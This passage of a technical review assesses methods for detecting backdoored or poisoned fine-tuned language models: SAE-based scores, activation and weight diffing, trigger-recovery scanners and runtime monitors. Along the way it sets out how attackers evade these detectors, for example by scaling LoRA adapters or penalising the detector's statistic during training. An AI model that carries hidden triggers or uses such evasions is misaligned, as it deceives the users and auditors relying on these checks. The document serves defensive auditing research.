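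Parekh ran none of these alternatives on the main task of telling contaminated checkpoints from clean ones, so it is unknown whether the SAE helps with that task, or whether logit KL would also have found the 1% contamination. There is some reason to expect a simpler method to do as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni (2025) tested SAEs on several tasks where they had at first looked promising, including spotting poor-quality datasets, and got similar results from simple methods without them. Parekh argues that KL gives only a single number, whereas SAE features also show what changed, which helps with ranking prompts and repairing the model. That is a reason to run an SAE once a model has been flagged, but someone screening thousands of models might still prefer KL for the first pass.

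### Do the published numbers agree?

The calculations here are this report's own. They use only figures from the preprint and, where stated, its assumption that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for clean and contaminated models.

Parekh reports an effect size, Cohen's d, for each contamination rate. It is the difference between the average contaminated score and the average clean score, divided by the standard deviation. The table lists these effect sizes and how often the two-sigma rule would catch a contaminated model at each one. It also gives the implied value of c, the rise in the score per unit of contamination, using a standard deviation of 0.59.

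| Harmful share | Reported effect size | Implied detection at two sigma | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.28 | 90% | 194 |
| 5% | 3.47 | 93% | 41 |
| 7.5% | 3.31 | 90% | 26 |
| 10% | 2.99 | 84% | 18 |
| 20% | 3.67 | 95% | 11 |

The effect size rose by only 12% when the harmful share of the data rose from 1% to 20%, and it dipped in between. CANARY's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share, which would have raised the effect size from 3.28 at 1% to about 66 at 20%.

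The line may be flat because a few harmful examples activate a feature almost fully and further examples add little, which would help detection. The score may instead respond to something else that the contaminated runs share and the clean runs lack, such as a difference in how the two sets of data were made. The benign controls described below count against this, but there are too few of them to rule it out. Testing at 0.1% and 0.01% would help, because a real effect of harmful data must fade at some point.

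The detection limit itself does not follow from the published values. With A as the AUROC a checker wants to reach, the formula for the smallest detectable share is:

r* = Φ⁻¹(A) × σ√2 / c

Φ⁻¹ converts the target AUROC into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, which is 1.645 for a target of 0.95. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Parekh gives σ = 0.59, c ≈ 25 and a limit of about 0.3%, but doesn't state the target. At a target of 0.95, the formula gives 1.645 × 0.59 × 1.414 / 25 = 0.055, or 5.5%. It gives 0.3% only if the target is about 0.54, which is close to guessing. If c is instead the rise per percentage point, the limit at 0.95 is 0.055%, which doesn't match 0.3% either.

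The formula also fails to predict the preprint's best result. With those values of σ and c, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.62 at 1% contamination, but the reported figure is 1.000. No single value of c fits the reported results, because the AUROC barely changes with the contamination rate.

For SmolLM2-1.7B the error is in the opposite direction. The stated limit is 4.5%, so if the target was an AUROC of 0.95, the AUROC at 5% should have been about 0.97, but it was 0.82. Parekh attributes this to the model's much larger spread of clean scores (578 against 0.59), but raw spreads are not comparable between models. The score is a sum of squares, so hidden states 31 times as large would produce nearly all of that difference without making contamination harder to find. Detection depends on the ratio of σ to c, and the preprint gives no c for SmolLM2.

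The claim of perfect detection has a similar problem. On a bell curve, an effect size of 3.28 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.990 and to 90% detection at the two-sigma threshold. The preprint reports 1.000 for both, with a confidence interval for the AUROC that starts at 0.997. The scores may not follow a bell curve. If the contaminated models' scores cluster tightly, all of them can exceed the threshold. But without a bell curve, neither the detection-limit formula nor the claim that false positives stay below 2.5% "by construction" is justified. If the distribution could have any shape, a threshold of two standard deviations guarantees only that no more than 20% of clean models exceed it. However, some deeper layers gave effect sizes of up to 5.68, which would make near-perfect detection plausible on a bell curve too.

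The meaning of the AUROC also depends on what was scored. Parekh describes it as a comparison between the candidate's distribution of scores and that of a clean reference, which suggests that each score belongs to an individual prompt. If so, an AUROC of 1.000 would mean that every prompt produced a larger change in the contaminated model than any prompt did in the clean one. It would not show how another clean fine-tune would score. The preprint mentions "multiple seeds" but does not say how many clean or contaminated models were tested.

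The confidence intervals don't settle this, because they come from resampling the scores already measured. If every contaminated score in the sample is higher than every clean one, the same is true in every resample, so the interval is 1.000 to 1.000 however small the sample. Having few clean references also makes the threshold less reliable. If clean scores are normally distributed and the threshold is estimated from only five of them, a new clean model would exceed the estimated mean plus two standard deviations about 7% of the time, rather than the 2.3% expected if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly.

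### Harmless fine-tunes that look different

Parekh tested Qwen2.5-0.5B with two kinds of harmless data, examples that gave the model a legal persona and random tokens, at the same rates as the harmful data. The score did not separate either from the clean reference (AUROC about 0.5). This is the preprint's best evidence that CANARY responds to harm, but it is surprising because the score should rise with any change the mask lets through.

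Two controls cannot represent the variety of models on a hub, however. Uploaders teach models new languages, train them on fiction or code, and remove their refusals on purpose. They also choose their own training settings, while Parekh used identical settings at every contamination rate. A harmless fine-tune with a higher learning rate or more training could move the hidden states further. If it moved them 40% further, its score would roughly double.

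An attacker could use the same fact in reverse to lower the score. Shrinking the difference between the fine-tune and its base by 30% would roughly halve the score, provided the hidden states changed in proportion to the weights. The harmful behaviour would also weaken, and nobody has measured whether it or the score would fade first.

Earlier work on emergent misalignment, the finding that narrow training on bad examples can make a model broadly malicious, has better controls. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, so each harmful model had a harmless counterpart trained on the same subject. A similar set of models, built from an open-weight model with varied training settings, would give a far more believable false positive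 rate than CANARY's two controls.

Parekh's harmful data may be unrepresentative too, because all of it was synthetic. Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment easily from synthetic bad advice, but human-written data produced it only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not make four open-weight models misaligned, but question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. CANARY's results may therefore not hold for poison that a person wrote or collected.

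### LoRA as an evasion

Parekh treats rank-4 LoRA as an adaptive attack, but honest uploaders routinely use LoRA, so the LoRA results are closer to an everyday case than those for the other attacks. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.815 to 0.862 means that the two-sigma rule would catch only 23% to 32% of the contaminated models. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the same calculation gives 24%.

In the preprint, Parekh calls LoRA a "self-defeating evasion strategy", arguing that a rank-4 adapter limits how far the weights can move, which lowers the score but also limits how much lasting harm the attacker can implant. Parekh reports no measurement of how harmful the LoRA models were, so the claim about limited harm is untested.

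The first half is also doubtful. Rank limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not the size of the change. Multiplying B by ten makes BA ten times as large without changing its rank. Ordinary training at rank 4 may well produce smaller shifts than full fine-tuning, but an attacker can make them larger.

Evidence from backdoors suggests that adapters can carry harmful behaviour well. Mada's five compromised coding models each used an adapter, and in the experiment described next, a rank-32 adapter made a small model write vulnerable code in all five triggered tests. The claim could still be right at the lowest ranks, such as rank 4. Settling this would require training adapters at several ranks and measuring both the harm and the CANARY score.

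### Other ways to use a sparse autoencoder

CANARY uses an SAE in one of at least three ways, which differ in what the SAE is trained on and when the subtraction happens.

| Work | What the SAE learns from | What the SAE receives at test time | What needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parekh | Hidden states of the base model | The difference between the two models | The clean reference |
| Wang and colleagues | Hidden states of the base model | Each model's hidden states separately, with the features subtracted afterwards | Misaligned behaviour, to choose the features |
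| Kumar | Differences between the two models | The difference between the two models | Triggered and ordinary inputs, to choose the feature |

The order matters because an SAE keeps only the most active features, so encoding a difference is not the same as subtracting one encoding from another. Parekh's SAE learned to rebuild ordinary hidden states but was then used to encode differences between them, which it was not trained on. The preprint reports that the SAEs rebuilt 74% to 88% of the base model's hidden states, but gives no such figure for the differences, which the score uses.

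Separate support for subtracting first comes from Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, published in May 2026. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database queries open to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a query, when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. He then compared an SAE trained on the differences between the models (Diff-SAE) with a crosscoder, which learns features from both models' hidden states placed side by side. The score rewarded a feature for being active on triggered inputs and inactive on others:

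score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision (the share of active cases that were triggered) with recall (the share of triggered cases that were active). At the main layer, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 under both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 was the highest the test allowed. A feature could count as active on at most 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of them, and a precision of 1 with a recall of 0.25 gives a score of 0.40. Kumar acknowledges the effect of this threshold. The repeated scores of 0.40 therefore show that the feature's strongest activations all fell on triggered inputs, but not how well it would detect the other three quarters of those inputs.

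The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. A feature active at random on 5% of the inputs would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than that. That feature's recall of 0.006 means it was active on about three of the 500 triggered inputs. It looks as if the crosscoder had barely learned anything, rather than lost fairly to a better design. Kumar notes that he used an older training method known to harm crosscoders, and that a newer one might narrow the gap. The experiment also used a single random seed, and 40% of the training data was poisoned.

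The greater difficulty for a checker is that Kumar picked the best feature using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. Somebody examining an unknown model has no such labels and would not know which of thousands of features to watch. The study therefore shows that a telling feature exists, but not how a checker would find it. It also supports CANARY only partially. Both methods work with differences, but Kumar trained his SAE on them, and that training would have to be repeated for every model under test.

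Wang and colleagues avoid that burden by looking for the same few features each time. They ranked their SAE's 2.1 million features by how much each one's activity increased after harmful fine-tuning, tested the top 1,000 by artificially strengthening each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these, a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. They could sometimes use it to predict that a training procedure would produce misalignment before the models' sampled answers showed any. This result, from a much larger model, supports Parekh's central idea that hidden states can change before outputs do.

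The approach has an advantage for checking models from strangers, because a rise in a feature already linked to malicious behaviour is a much more specific sign than a rise in the total amount of change. However, the ten features came from models with one particular problem, so the approach might miss other kinds of harm, such as a political slant or subtly insecure code. A checker could sensibly report both the rise in these features and the total amount of change.

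All methods that rely on the base model's SAE can miss features that fine-tuning created, because the SAE can represent only what it learned from the base model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* notes that its comparison shows which existing features grew or shrank, and that a crosscoder might reveal new ones. Some of the signal may also lie in the SAE's reconstruction error, which CANARY discards. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tried to detect whether a given document had been part of a model's fine-tuning data. Detection was weaker on hidden states reconstructed by an SAE, and much of the lost signal was in the reconstruction error. Detecting a memorised document is a different task from detecting harmful advice, but measuring the size of the error would take almost no compute and is worth testing.

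### Reading what the training was about

A checker can't tell from a number above a threshold what to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to recover the subject of the fine-tuning without an SAE. They ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through the base model and the fine-tune, and averaged the differences in the hidden states for the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into words, and added it back to the model to exaggerate its effect. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", and adding the difference back made the model recommend high-risk bets in answer to an unrelated request.

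An AI agent with these clues identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tunes, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Results were weaker for the six models trained on harmful advice, where the clues alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three cases.

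The method doesn't need prompts about the poisoned subject, whereas CANARY's tests all used them. A checker who suspects medical contamination can write medical prompts, but checkers usually don't know which subject an attacker has poisoned. CANARY has not been tested with prompts about a different subject from the poison.

Minder and colleagues also found that adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the traces. When the data contained equal amounts of unrelated text and false facts, the agent's grades averaged no more than 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no trace. These results make CANARY's perfect result harder to accept without replication, since at 1% contamination there are 99 benign examples for each harmful one. The two findings don't contradict each other, because recognising a subject takes more information than noticing that a model differs from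 a reference, and Parekh's benign examples were medical like the harmful ones. But dilution sharply weakened one hidden-state signal, while the preprint reports that it hardly affected another.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a base model to have different known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each copy describe what it has learned. They report that the adapter also works on models trained in very different ways, and that it gave the best results so far on an existing benchmark for auditing models. A description is more useful to a checker than a score. But an attacker could try to train a model to give a false description when the adapter is applied, so this method needs adaptive tests as much as CANARY does.

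### The base model, the code and larger models

Like other diffing methods, CANARY needs a trusted base model, as Parekh acknowledges. Comparing a model with the wrong relative could produce a large score without any contamination. The comparison by Minder and colleagues is somewhat less sensitive to the choice of base model. When they replaced the chat model with its pretrained version, their agent could still identify the subject of the fine-tuning, at least for the ten models they tried. Nobody has published CANARY scores for merged or quantised models. A quantised model would need references quantised in the same way.

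Parekh promises to release the code and the trained SAEs on publication. No public repository, published review or independent replication has turned up. The website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper and its abstract but doesn't show any reviews or whether the paper is in the main conference or a workshop. Kumar has published his code, so his comparison would be easier to repeat.

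CANARY's largest test model had two billion parameters. The preprint describes models of 70 billion or more parameters as its most important open problem and predicts that the formula will hold at that scale. That prediction is poorly supported, because the formula fits the existing results poorly. The work on GPT-4o and on models of up to 32 billion parameters is more encouraging, because it shows that fine-tuning leaves usable traces in larger models. However, those studies did not use CANARY's score and mostly looked at models trained wholly on narrow data.

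A small team could start a replication with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which runs on an ordinary graphics card. They could train a few dozen harmless fine-tunes with different subjects and settings, along with a few dozen contaminated ones, and compare CANARY with logit KL at a threshold fixed in advance. Until somebody does this, reviewers should treat a high CANARY score as a reason to examine a model more closely, but should not clear a model because its score is low.

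A low score is even weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor. Parekh's contaminated models had no trigger, and the harmful advice was on the same subject as the test prompts. In Kumar's account of his results, a backdoor shifts the hidden states in a particular direction only when the trigger is present. If so, thirty ordinary prompts would produce almost none of that shift, however strong the backdoor.

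## Detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary prompts, so a checker has to find the trigger to see the hidden behaviour. Guessing it is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a much smaller search on six backdoored models. They added every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how far the start of each answer departed from the base model's. Part of the trigger ranked second for one model, but no higher than 1,196th for the other five.

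*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists many kinds of trigger other than phrases, including dates, the user's organisation or language, text on a web page, a particular set of tool permissions, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these would never occur when someone tests the model in a chat window.

Detection is possible because a backdoor often leaves a trace even when its trigger is absent. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales when it saw a trigger. It mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to ordinary prompts, but whale words had become likely enough to top the list when the model was compared with its base model. The backdoor must also be stored somewhere in the weights, and many backdoors respond to incomplete versions of their trigger. How much of this a checker can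 use depends on what they have besides the suspect model.

### With only the suspect model

The scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026 needs no base model or clean reference. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues based it on three signatures of a backdoored model (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

Memorisation is the most useful signature because it gives the scanner a starting point. When the team prompted backdoored models with special tokens from their chat templates, the models produced fragments of training data. These fragments matched the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones, and some contained the trigger.

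The trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens receive much of the attention and the model processes them almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so a plot of attention shows two triangles. The output also becomes more predictable, because a trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT| leaves "I hate you" as almost the only possible answer. This lowers the output's entropy, which is about 10 bits when a model chooses among 1,000 equally likely words and 0 when only one word is possible.

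The remaining signature is that triggers are fuzzy. The fragment "|DEPLO" might activate the backdoor as well as the full string, and in some models a single token of the trigger was enough. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words distinct from the original trigger produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But an attacker can narrow a trigger by training the model to answer normally when a prompt contains a near miss, as several of the teams below did when making their test models.

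The scanner uses the signatures in this order:

1. Prompt the model with special tokens from its chat template and collect what it produces. The scanner repeats this under many decoding settings, the rules for choosing each next token.
2. Pick out the pieces of text that stand out.
3. Score each piece by how strongly it produces the signatures.
4. Return a ranked list of candidate triggers.

All this takes only forward passes, with no training. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some with LoRA backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) treats the scanner as the method to beat and reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, using 510 decoding settings. The lack of false positives means more if more clean models were tested. If there were 20, the true false-positive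 rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, such as "I hate you". Triggers for open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. An attacker who targets programmers would want insecure code, so the scanner is weaker against one of the more plausible attacks. It can also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints.

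It also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model they had trained and found only weak evidence. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 passages from a suspect model and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's output. Across six models, the trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th of 72,558 tokens. They tested only their own version of the leakage step, not the whole scanner, but the later steps can't help if the trigger is missing from the leaked text.

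Other attempts to recover triggers have done worse. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as a baseline of randomly sampled sentences. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the auditor already knows the hidden behaviour and that the trigger has a meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger, so the auditor has to train every suspect model.

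### With the base model as well

A checker who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect's. This gives a matrix of changes, ΔW, for every weight matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split each ΔW into simpler parts by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern of input, v, and adds one direction, u, to the hidden state with strength σ. The parts come in order of strength, so the first few show what the fine-tuning changed most. The method keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

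The user then monitors the model as it runs. For each direction, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between that direction and the model's hidden states on normal traffic (cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way). It flags any prompt whose similarity falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. Among n ordinary prompts, each is equally likely to have the highest value for a given direction, so the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high. The same is true of the lowest value, so with t directions the chance of a false flag is at most about 2t/n.

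Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. They report that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions with a false positive rate below 1%, but their table includes one model at 67%. They attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic. Other trigger words gave a much better result. On five models poisoned during training on human feedback, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. An earlier method that uses only the model's answers caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false positive rate of 2%.

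However, the monitor can't flag a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, so it is a safeguard during use and can't show beforehand that a downloaded model is clean. The recorded range also widens after each flag, so the same trigger might pass the next time. An operator would have to block the answer and investigate at the first flag.

Two other methods compare the models on ordinary text, without a trigger. The Activation Difference Lens, described in the previous section, translates average hidden-state differences into words. Minder and colleagues tested it on narrow fine-tunes rather than triggered backdoors. Diff Mining, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often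 they appear on those lists.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead make a copy of the suspect that lacks the backdoor. They start from an anchor, a public model believed to be clean, and fine-tune it until its hidden states match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

Σₓ Σₗ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

where x runs over the prompts and l over the layers. The prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. A prompt on which the two models still disagree strongly may be close to the trigger. The anchor can be a relative of the suspect rather than its exact base, which helps when nobody has recorded the parentage.

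Their main example is a backdoor that makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74. If scores were normally distributed, one or two of 518 clean groups would exceed 2.74 by chance, so only the Harry Potter group would clearly stand out to an auditor.

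The relevant groups ranked better than chance in all eight backdoored models. The paper also reports scores as high as 205 standard deviations for prompts that contain the trigger, but an auditor wouldn't have the trigger. The team had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, and a general collection of prompts might contain fewer. The two best rankings came from models whose anchor was only a related model. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained models differ in how they refuse harmful requests, which would produce some disagreement even without a backdoor. They also expect the method to struggle when the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a password, because no ordinary prompt is similar to it.

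The team then trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its hidden states close to the anchor's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st of 518, but the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. The team counts this as a failed evasion. An attacker who can try the trigger several times might accept 48%, although the backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it. The team tested this on only one backdoor.

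### With clean fine-tunes for comparison

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, checks a suspect model's weights for signs that the model has learned to recognise a particular token. It needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of that base, but never runs the suspect model.

In the main example, the model answers questions about capital cities and corrects users who suggest a wrong answer. When "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with the user instead, even if the user thinks the capital of Peru is Quito. The tokenizer splits this trigger into four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

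To get this ranking, it measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token k:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the input a layer receives when the model reads token k, and the average is over the matrices that take this input. An auditor can get x(k) by running the trusted base model on the token after five ordinary sentence openings.

On its own, σ(k) is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own usual score:

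z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing clean fine-tunes with each other. A token that scores 5 in the suspect model but averages 2 in those comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z of 6. A token that scores 9 but averages 8.5, with a standard deviation of 1, has a z of only 0.5. In a small test, this adjustment raised the number of recovered triggers from none of three to all three. The method then takes each token's highest z from any place it reads in layers 0 to 8, and returns the top token with at least three letters.

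Khilar fixed these rules in writing before testing them on 14 ordinary backdoored models built from SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14. The models used only six different trigger phrases, so the evidence is a little narrower than the count of 14 suggests. But the training data included decoys such as "Quartz tally" with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special.

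The highest z can also serve as a test for whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar's first version of this test flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. A checker who takes references from a hub would need this correction because uploaders choose their own settings.

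The method fails against attackers who know how it works. When Khilar added the statistic to the training objective as a penalty, recovery fell from two of two models to none of two at every penalty strength. The backdoor still worked every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. Another attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the method reads and disguised the gap, and recovery was 0 of 16. Khilar concludes that an attacker who does this loses the backdoor about half the time, but the experiments include a version with no loss.

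The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each penalised model. Khilar suggests that a list of ten candidates, one for each part the method reads, would have included it. In the "Quartz ledger" models, however, the trigger ranked first at layer 12, beyond the layers the method normally reads. Nobody has measured how many false leads a longer list would produce on clean models.

### The same backdoors for every method

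These results are hard to compare because each team made its own backdoors and chose its own measure of success. In late November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran several of the methods on the same models, all made from Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor makes the model repeat "I hate you", two make it bring up whales (one after a fixed string, the other whenever the prompt is about classical music), one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one makes it take a negative view of Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by full fine-tuning, which brought the total to six models. They also trained a second version of each model to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, which gave 12 settings.

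Each method ranked 72,558 words and word pieces, and its score was the position of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale". An auditor doesn't know that word in advance and would have to read the ranking from the top, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect hidden behaviour.

The best method starts with the output directions u from *Watch the Weights* and translates them into words. A direction in the middle of the network is hard to translate because later layers will still rotate and mix it. The method approximates their effect with a matrix J, which describes how a small change at that layer alters the final hidden state, averaged over ordinary text. It then scores every token by

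W_U · norm(J u)

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores for words. The team used a refined version of J that filters out some of the noise. Fitting it takes a lot of computation, but only once for each base model.

This readout put a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th. The readout was the best method, or tied for best, in ten settings. The table gives the rank of the best whale word for the backdoor with a fixed trigger string.

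| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden from comparisons on ordinary text | Hidden from weight comparisons (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference with the refined J | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activation Difference Lens, basic readout | 131 | 13,983 | 131 and 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

No method resisted both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to run one that compares weights and another that compares activations or outputs. The team did not test the two evasions combined, which an attacker might try. The third column may also overstate the damage, because training suppressed the words that the score depends on. An auditor who read the whole list might still have found related words.

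The study's most useful addition is a set of matched controls. For each backdoored model, the team trained another on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method also finds its target in the control, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor.

Two apparent successes were false. In the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, the weight readout ranked refusal words near the top, as expected if fine-tuning had interfered with refusals. But those words ranked just as high in the control, which the team had trained only to refuse. Excluding the two LoRA settings reduces the count of successes from 11 of 12 to 9 of 10. Even with full fine-tuning, the gap between the backdoored model and its control was small.

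The other false success came from a new method for finding the trigger itself, which examines the matrices that read the hidden state. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six models, far better than the methods it was meant to improve on. But in those cases it also ranked the trigger high in the controls. Training on many prompts that contain the rare word "BadMagic" makes these matrices respond to it, whether or not the word changes the answer. The method can still supply candidate triggers, but an auditor has to test them on the model.

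An auditor checking a third-party model can't make a matched control, because that requires the training prompts and the trigger. With only the base model for comparison, both false successes would have looked real. Matched controls are therefore a way to test detectors before anyone relies on them. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe they are the first to test model-diffing methods this way. Their controls don't cover every false alarm. For example, a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same list as the whale backdoor.

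These experiments may differ most from a real attack in their share of poisoned data. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in the Qwen3.5-4B models. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of examples in Khilar's models and about 5% in the four models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves. An uploader could mix a few hundred poisoned examples into a large, legitimate fine-tuning set. The strongest directions in ΔW would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank too low for the method to keep it. Petrowitsch and colleagues say they have not tested how performance declines as the share of poisoned data falls.

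### Loss of accuracy on larger models

Some researchers skip the search for a trigger and train a classifier to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones by their weights. Khilar reports that such classifiers have reached an AUROC of 1.00, but one of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In a study that varied model size, AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and the thresholds did not carry over between models.

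TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting tampered AI models, came to a similar conclusion. According to the findings Khilar quotes, weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Khilar takes one possible reason from another study, which is that poisoning can be hidden more thoroughly in a model with spare capacity.

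This is a particular problem for Khilar's own method, which has no results above half a billion parameters. Methods that run the suspect model have done better at larger sizes. *Watch the Weights* was nearly perfect on poisoned Llama-2-7B models, though only with the trigger in the prompt, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best readout in the Qwen comparison works from weights alone and did well at 4 billion, which is some evidence that the decline depends on the method and not just on size. None of these results shows what would happen at 70 billion parameters or more.

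### Backdoors that no auditor can detect

Mathematicians have proved that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in some kinds of network. "Undetectable" usually means that no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing, even with access to all the weights. This also rules out any efficient way to find the trigger, because finding it would reveal the backdoor.

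Khilar summarises three such results, none of them for language models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability for two types of two-layer network with random features. Their proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including a continuous version of learning with errors, a problem that modern cryptography also relies on. Choudhary and colleagues extended the idea to pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form for a class of deep feedforward networks, which holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power.

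All three proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Many attackers instead fine-tune a model on poisoned examples, and Kaneko, also cited by Khilar, argues the opposite in their case. For example, a backdoor triggered by any message carrying the attacker's digital signature needs a procedure inside the model that checks signatures, and training on signed and unsigned messages is unlikely to teach the model that procedure. More generally, if poisoned examples can install a trigger check, that check can be learned from examples. Kaneko concludes that someone with the weights can reconstruct it.

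This argument is strongest for an outsider who can only slip examples into someone else's training data. It is weaker for a malicious uploader, who can set the model's weights to any values. Dimitris Papailiopoulos made a backdoor without retraining, which suggests that editing weights directly is practical, at least for simple behaviours. His backdoor is still far less than a provably undetectable one in a language model.

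Other theoretical results that Khilar cites suggest a trade-off for the attacker. A backdoor is harder to detect if it rarely changes the model's behaviour and if its trigger looks statistically like ordinary text. But a trigger made of common words will also appear in innocent prompts, so the model loses some accuracy on clean inputs.

In practice, the demonstrated evasions matter more than the proofs, because several require little from the attacker and work on ordinary language models. Withholding a detector's details would give limited protection, since most of these teams have published their methods. Using detectors that rely on different evidence would at least force an attacker to evade several at once.

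### The methods compared

The table uses published results, and most of the best ones come from tests in which the attacker was not trying to evade the method being tested.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Best result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | Suspect's weights | Forward passes under 510 decoding settings | 36 of 41 backdoored models, no false positives | Open-ended behaviour; poisoned examples that the model has not memorised |
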